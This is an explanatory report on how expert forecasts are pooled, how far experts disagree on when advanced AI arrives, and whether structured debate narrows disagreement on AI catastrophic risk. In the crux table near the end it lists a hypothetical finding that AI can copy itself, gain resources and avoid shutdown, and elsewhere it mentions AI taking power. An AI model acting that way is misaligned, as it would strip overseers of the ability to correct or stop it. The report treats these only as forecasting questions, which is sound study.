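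Disagreement among forecasters generally understated their uncertainty. The standard deviation across their point forecasts was usually smaller than the average standard deviation they gave for their own forecasts, especially for forecasts only a few months ahead. Disagreement also varied much more from year to year than the forecasters' own uncertainty did. Still, the two tended to rise and fall together, so disagreement does provide some information about uncertainty.

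In 2010, Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng offered an explanation for why disagreement among forecasters only partly reflects uncertainty. They showed that uncertainty about the economy equals disagreement plus the expected size of future shocks that would affect every forecast, such as a war or an oil crisis. Disagreement is a reasonable guide in calm periods, when those shocks are small, but in unstable periods forecasters can agree closely and still have good reason to be unsure. They also found that disagreement is a less reliable guide for longer forecasts, because there is more time for shocks to occur.

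A forecast about an unbuilt machine usually covers a long period in an unstable environment, so the spread of experts' median dates is a poor measure of how uncertain the date is. Asking each expert for a range helps. When researchers have done this for the economic effects of AI, each forecaster's own uncertainty has usually added more to the total than disagreement between forecasters. But the record on energy costs suggests that experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, so even the total may be too small.

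### Rules for combining forecasts

Pooling means combining several people's forecasts into one by a stated rule. The simplest rule is the mean, which weights every expert equally. There is a lot of evidence that simple combinations work. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* quotes a 1989 review by Robert Clemen, who found earlier results "virtually unanimous" that combining forecasts improves accuracy.

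With perfect information, a good forecaster should usually get more weight than a bad one. In practice the weights have to be estimated from past forecasts, and there are seldom enough of these. Estimating each expert's skill, and the correlations between experts, therefore introduces new errors. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* gives this as one explanation for why simple rules do so well. Diebold and colleagues also showed that the equally weighted mean is the best weighted average if all the experts' errors have the same variance and the same correlation.

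The median is the middle forecast. For the forecasts of 2030, 2040 and 2080 it is 2040, only five years from the true date, because it ignores how far away 2080 is. Rowe and Wright recommended equal weights in general, but thought that a median, or a mean that leaves out the most extreme values, may be better when a few extreme forecasts would distort the result. However, an extreme forecast is sometimes right, and the median would be the same whether that forecast was 2080 or 2580.

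For probabilities, a third common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. Pooling n forecasts this way means multiplying their odds, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would be contradictory, because the pooled chances that an event happens and that it doesn't would not add up to 100%.

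None of the three rules accounts for whether the experts relied on the same evidence. Suppose two engineers start at 50% on whether a prototype will work. Each then runs a different test, and each test alone justifies raising the probability to 70%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 70%. But someone who saw both tests should put the probability at about 84%, because each test multiplies the odds by 7 ÷ 3, and together they raise the odds from 1 to about 5.4. If the engineers had instead read the same test report, 70% would have been correct.

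Forecasting researchers therefore often extremize a pooled probability, meaning they move it away from 50%. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the example, a power of 2 turns 70% into 84%. The right power depends on how much of their information the forecasters share, so correlation among experts matters here too. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a formula that raises the geometric mean of the odds to a power. On predictions by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events, it was more accurate than several widely used pooling rules.

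That is good evidence for short-range political questions, where researchers can estimate the power from questions that have already resolved. It is weaker evidence for speculative technology, where the starting point is also a problem. Moving a forecast away from 50% makes sense if 50% was a reasonable view before anyone saw the evidence. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both put the chance of a disaster at 2%. If both started at 50%, each has found strong evidence against the disaster, and the combined probability is about 0.04%. If both started at 0.1%, each has found strong evidence for it, and the combined probability is about 29%.

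Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that weights experts by their answers to test questions. The organizer asks the experts about quantities in their field that they don't know but the organizer does, or soon will. For each quantity, an expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect about one true value to fall below her 5th percentile, nine between her 5th and 50th, nine between her 50th and 95th, and one above her 95th.

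Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert did by chance. If four of 20 true values fell below an expert's range, four fell above it, and six fell in each of its two parts, her score would be about 0.006. Experts also get a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be safe with very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration is too poor may get no weight.

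In a 2017 paper, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies that had used the method. They calculated the weights from most of the test questions and checked them on the rest. On a measure that combines calibration and narrowness, the weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated on the questions held back. Cooke invented the method, but 26 out of 33 would be very unlikely by chance if it had no advantage.

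The harder problem for speculative technology is choosing the test questions. An organizer can ask battery researchers about last year's battery prices, and their answers are probably some guide to how well they would judge next year's. It is less clear that any question with a known answer resembles one about a machine that would be the first of its kind.

### Pooling 25% and 0.1%

Different rules for combining forecasts give similar results when the forecasts are close together. The mean of 40% and 50% is 45%, for example, and the geometric mean of odds is about 44.9%. But the choice of rule matters a great deal when two groups of equally qualified experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and 0.1%.

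The mean of the two forecasts, 25% and 0.1%, is 12.55%, and the median is the same because there are only two. Their odds are 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.333 and 0.001 ÷ 0.999 = 0.001. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product, 0.0183, which is a probability of about 1.8%.

| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Mean or median | 12.6% |
| Mean, with three times the weight on the 25% group | 18.8% |
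| Mean, with three times the weight on the 0.1% group | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds, raised to the power 1.5 | 0.25% |

The highest figure in the table is about 75 times the lowest, although every row uses the same two opinions.

Each rule assumes a different reason for the disagreement. The mean is right for a reader who thinks one group has the correct probability but can't tell which, and who therefore sees a 50% chance that the risk is 25% and a 50% chance that it is almost zero. The geometric mean fits better if both groups are estimating the same thing and each has misjudged the odds by some factor, one too high and the other too low. If the groups disagree because their members chose the field for opposite reasons, neither assumption is obviously correct.

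The rules also differ in which group has more influence on the result. If the sceptical group changed its answer from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean would move only from 12.55% to 12.50%. The geometric mean would fall from 1.8% to about 0.06%, and if the sceptics said exactly zero, it would be zero too. So the mean is very sensitive to the high estimate, while an extremely low estimate can nearly determine the geometric mean. This second effect is a serious problem if a tiny probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it, as Ord and colleagues argued about safety reports.

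No pooling rule avoids every inconsistency. Suppose new evidence doubles the odds for both groups. The geometric mean of odds doubles too, so pooling before or after seeing the evidence gives the same result. With the mean, pooling first gives 22.3% and pooling afterwards gives 20.1%. But the mean is more consistent when an event can happen in more than one way. Suppose there are two routes to the catastrophe that can't both occur. The worried group gives them probabilities of 20% and 5%, and the sceptics give each 0.05%. Pooling each route separately and adding the results still gives 12.55% with the mean, but with the geometric mean of odds it gives 1.6% instead of 1.8%.

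Even when a rule treats every person equally, its result depends on who was invited. If the organizers survey 90 sceptics and 30 worried experts, the median is 0.1%, and if the numbers are reversed it rises to 25% without anyone changing their mind. The organizers could give each group equal weight, but then they would have to decide what counts as a group.

A pooled figure may still be useful, for instance to someone who needs a single number for a cost calculation. But neither 12.6% nor 1.8% is the view of anyone in either group, so whoever publishes such a figure should also publish the two original estimates and the rule used to combine them.

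## How far apart are AI experts on when advanced AI will arrive?

Recent expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from 2027 to after 2100. Much of that range comes from differences in how forecasters define advanced AI. One may be predicting when a machine could replace an AI researcher, and another when a machine could replace every worker, including surgeons and electricians. But even forecasts that answer the same question can differ by decades.

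### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest series of surveys, which go to people who have recently published in leading AI venues. It asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about "full automation of labour", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, not what firms will adopt.

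*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

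| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The researchers get these dates by asking each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitting a smooth curve through them, and averaging everyone's curves. If one respondent gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50% by 2040, which neither of them believes. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

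The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two. The 2023 survey also drew on researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference to the answers.

The same respondents changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less. Thirty-two tasks appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and their expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of them, the date moved later. The 13-year shift may have occurred because the hardest tasks, which may not be on the list, suddenly looked easier. But it may also reflect a general change of mood that respondents had not worked through task by task.

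The people who answer these surveys may not be typical of the field. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts took names. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate nearly all the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

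Earlier samples could lean the other way. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) looked at who had answered a 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI. People who attend AGI conferences usually already believe that AGI can be built.

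### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents' forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. This gap is strange. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents put it decades later in all four surveys, so the gap is not due to one unusual sample.

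Grace and colleagues did not know why the two questions got different answers, but they offered several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be replaced by machines, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" does. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instruction.

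The last mistake is easy to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the RAND Corporation, describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's own wording rules that out. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and people checked and revised it.)

Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half how likely it was to exist within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In the 2023 survey, the first group's answers put the 50% date at about 2040, and the second group's put it at about 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, because nobody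 knows which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts.

A small change in the target can also shift forecasts by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

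AI Impacts mostly surveys academic authors, about once a year at most. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions every month to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and to members of the public for comparison. Some questions resolve against a published measurement, such as a benchmark score. Others have no agreed measurement, so the panel itself votes on the outcome at a later date.

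The AGI question is of the second kind. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

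The median expert gave advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

"AGI by 2050" therefore overstates what the experts expect, because the date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

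| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the medians come from separate answers and may not describe any one person's view. It also depends on when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system appears.

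Across LEAP's forecasts, about half of the total variance has come from panelists' uncertainty about their own answers and about half from disagreement between panelists. If they all moved to the same central forecast but remained as uncertain as before, the standard deviation would fall by only about 29% (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). Most panelists are not firmly committed to a date that others reject.

In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

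About three-quarters of these experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. The panel as a whole therefore moved slightly towards a larger impact. These figures concern AI's impact, so they don't show whether the panel's dates for AGI moved more.

### When a share of votes is not a probability

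Forecasting questions can cover things nobody can measure if a panel votes on the outcome, but the answers are easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

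The share of a panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid is different from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is, and 10% to call it rapid if it isn't, so her expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Bob is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects 24% of the panel to call it rapid because people judge progress differently. Both answer 24%, although Bob thinks there is no chance of rapid progress.

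Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out, including one who wrote a full analysis under the name titotal, and the institute corrected its report. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say events most closely match the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option. A member of the institute's staff replied that "best match" also covers anything slower. That is logically correct, but calling the scenario "slow" may still have led respondents to think the organizers considered it the minimum to expect.

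### Why some experts expect it within a few years

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Each generation of AI helps build a better one, and progress speeds up until the systems are far more capable than people. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

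The group has since changed its dates several times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By January 2026 Kokotajlo was saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and the group's new forecast put superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*. In April Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

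The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. They also put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

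Their main new evidence was a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI speeding up its own development is the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs. But the report relies on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on data that are not public, as Noahpinion notes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, so outsiders can't check it properly.

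Within a year, the same people pushed their dates back by several years and then brought them forward by several years. They should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a forecast that has moved this much could easily move again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

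Some leaders of AI companies have named similar dates. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that his company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define that prediction precisely enough to test and gives it about a 6% chance. Leaders of AI companies see systems that outsiders don't, but they also benefit when investors believe success is near.

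Some prominent academics support the idea too. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI development. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the paper says that in some tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Why others expect it later

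Yann LeCun thinks the leading companies are using the wrong method. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine *Alliancy*. He has argued for years that a system trained mainly to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has long complained that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data. He dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction.

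If LeCun and Marcus are right that larger versions of today's systems won't be enough, somebody could still find the missing method next year or in 40 years. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, and 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be.

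Other sceptics accept that AI is improving fast but doubt that it will set off an intelligence explosion. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified model where each unit of progress leads to a further r units, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r) when r is below 1 and grows without limit when r is 1 or more. Naam's estimate would correspond to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so the feedback would add only 11–25% to progress from other sources. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

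The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They found that AI progress has sped up, but that each step has cost more than the last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. This result is consistent with both views, because a new kind of model might raise the speed of progress once without making it keep rising.

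Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI could in principle improve itself recursively, but the academics were more sceptical that this would produce explosive growth. The company researchers may have been less sceptical because they know more about how much AI already speeds up their work, or because they joined those companies already expecting rapid progress. We can't separate these explanations with 25 interviews.

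### Where a trend line stops helping

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, notes that the time horizon has recently doubled about every 3.5 months and argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI can do well on such tests without becoming AGI, the fast trend will slow down, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

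A rough projection shows how much depends on the first two. In May 2026 METR estimated that a model called Mythos could complete tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes with an 80% success rate. If AI can replace programmers once it can do a task that takes a person a month (167 hours), that task length has to double 5.8 times. If the task has to be one that takes a year (2,000 hours), it has to double 9.3 times.

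| Horizon doubles every | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |

Halving the trend's speed and making the target task 12 times longer delays the projected date by less than four years. Someone who accepts this kind of projection and still expects AGI in 2050 must therefore think that the trend will slow much more than this, or that long programming tasks are a poor guide to other work. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, gave a reason of the second kind when he told the *Guardian* that AI would need many more practical real-world skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen.

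Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasters who use the time horizon also disagree strongly about how much its growth will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different predicted dates. They acknowledge that nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

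### How much of the gap is a matter of definition?

A large part of the range in published forecasts comes from people using the same or similar names for different machines. The Cybernews poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22% of respondents said it already exists. Under AI Impacts' stricter requirement that machines can do every occupation, the date is 2098.

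Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Everyone in the Cybernews poll had read the same definition of AGI, but another 24% expected it within two years and 4% said that nobody can build it. LEAP also asked in what year an AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's test, which leaves little room for interpretation. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

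In the two large surveys, the experts' median date was 2050 for LEAP's AGI and 2042 for AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence. LEAP's date was later even though its experts answered more than a year after AI Impacts', when AI had progressed further. LEAP's AGI is also in some ways an easier target, since it excludes physical work and is allowed to cost five times as much as a person. The difference may be due to who answered, or to LEAP's use of the word "occupation", which was associated with later dates in every AI Impacts survey.

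Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for only some of the disagreement. They note that people with similar training, working in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. No survey has put every common definition to the same people, so the exact share is unknown. As a rough guide, changing the wording has moved a survey's date by 56 to 104 years, while the middle half of the typical LEAP expert's own forecast, on a single definition, covers 26 years.

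Recent results have done little to settle who is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast AI progress in 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such progress will lead to machines that can do everything else.

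## Does debate bring AI experts closer on catastrophic risk?

Experts disagree even more about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe than about when it will arrive. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1% (cited in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

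Most AI researchers fall between these two. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 of them gave such an outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question, asked of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk before it began. This figure may be higher partly because the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, and partly because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk.

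People may disagree this much because they haven't listened to each other for long enough. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by paying experts and forecasters to debate each other.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards people once events have shown who was right, so it can't reward a forecast about 2100. As a partial remedy, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict both events and other forecasters' judgements.

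The Forecasting Research Institute used this idea in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to its original report, the 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, though some of the institute's later posts reverse the two numbers. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and people who study existential risk at think tanks.

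Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage, the organizers combined the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to work together. In the fourth, participants read another team's reasoning before making their final forecasts.

The organizers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. On distant questions, they paid participants for predicting what the experts and the superforecasters would say. They also rewarded persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Paying for predictions of each group's answers gave everyone a reason to understand the other group, but forecasters could earn that money without changing their own minds, for instance by correctly predicting that the other group wouldn't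 change its view.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, so their disagreement about extinction came mostly from different expectations about the years after that.

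Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. They thought this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners weighing clues about the future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will embarrass them for decades.

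Some participants thought the debate on AI had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Peter McCluskey wrote that he hadn't noticed anybody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had half forgotten that intelligent people could think recent AI progress was mostly hype, so he was unprepared to argue against them. Damien Laird reported that comments and messages in his team dwindled as the tournament went on. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that the organizers had hoped experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to the same answers. He suggested that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them.

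### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, partly to answer these complaints. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds.

The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had put the chance of extinction through AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected each of them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The organizers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the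 groups doesn't measure how far apart typical experts are.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarize each other's positions.

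All the participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than usual, as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. This excludes a world in which AI takes power but most people survive.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
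| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

The worried group's median forecast went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. Even this small change may have had little to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, so it can't show how much the debate contributed.

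Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the remaining gap. In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Both understood that sceptics think killing everyone would be very hard and would require many separate things to go wrong, and that worried people think it is hard to make an AI's goals match human intentions (the alignment problem) and expect competition to make companies careless. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument without appreciating its strength. But lack of time, which Alexander had suspected, can't explain much of the gap.

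### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger dispute. An ideal crux would resolve soon and bring both sides together whatever the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and a worried person who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, which the sceptic thinks is 1% likely and the worried person 44%. In 2030 they would find out, and their disagreement about extinction would almost vanish.

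To look for cruxes, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated each participant's estimate of catastrophe if the event did not happen. They could do this because the estimates with and without the event, weighted by the chance of each case, must average to the participant's overall estimate of catastrophe.

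Someone who puts the risk at 20% and gives the event a 35% chance of happening might raise their estimate to 28% if it happened. To be consistent, they would then have to lower it to about 15.7% if it didn't. This would have been one of the more informative questions for a worried participant, although either answer would change the estimate by less than ten points.

The same arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect to change his mind. If he puts the risk at 0.1%, he can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising his forecast to 1% or higher, because 10% × 1% already makes up the full 0.1%. Expecting only a small change therefore needn't be a sign of stubbornness.

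The table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions, all about events by 2030. For comparison, the groups' initial medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
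| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| A panel agrees that there is a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

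The first question was among those expected to bring the groups closest together. If METR or a similar organization found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold. If several more years passed without such a finding, the worried group would be somewhat reassured. But learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

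Most questions that mattered to one group hardly mattered to the other. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but such a solution would cut the worried group's risk estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics cared more about whether AI had shown harmful behaviour in practice and whether anyone had developed a technology capable of killing everybody. Faster US economic growth, a common topic in arguments about AI, would not have changed either group's median estimate.

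The figures are rough. The researchers asked about the evaluators' finding twice, with slightly different wording. The first answers took about ten minutes and the second about an hour. Between the two, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of such a finding fell from 40% to 25%, and the sceptics' estimate of the risk if it happened rose from 0.25% to 1%. With 11 people on each side, a few changed answers can move a median a long way. The researchers didn't ask what would happen if several of these events occurred together, so the 5% applies to one question, not to everything people will learn by 2030.

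### Are the sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

Debates like these involve few people, and the participants are unusually willing to argue. Severin Field instead surveyed 111 people who work on or study machine learning, about 10% of those he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

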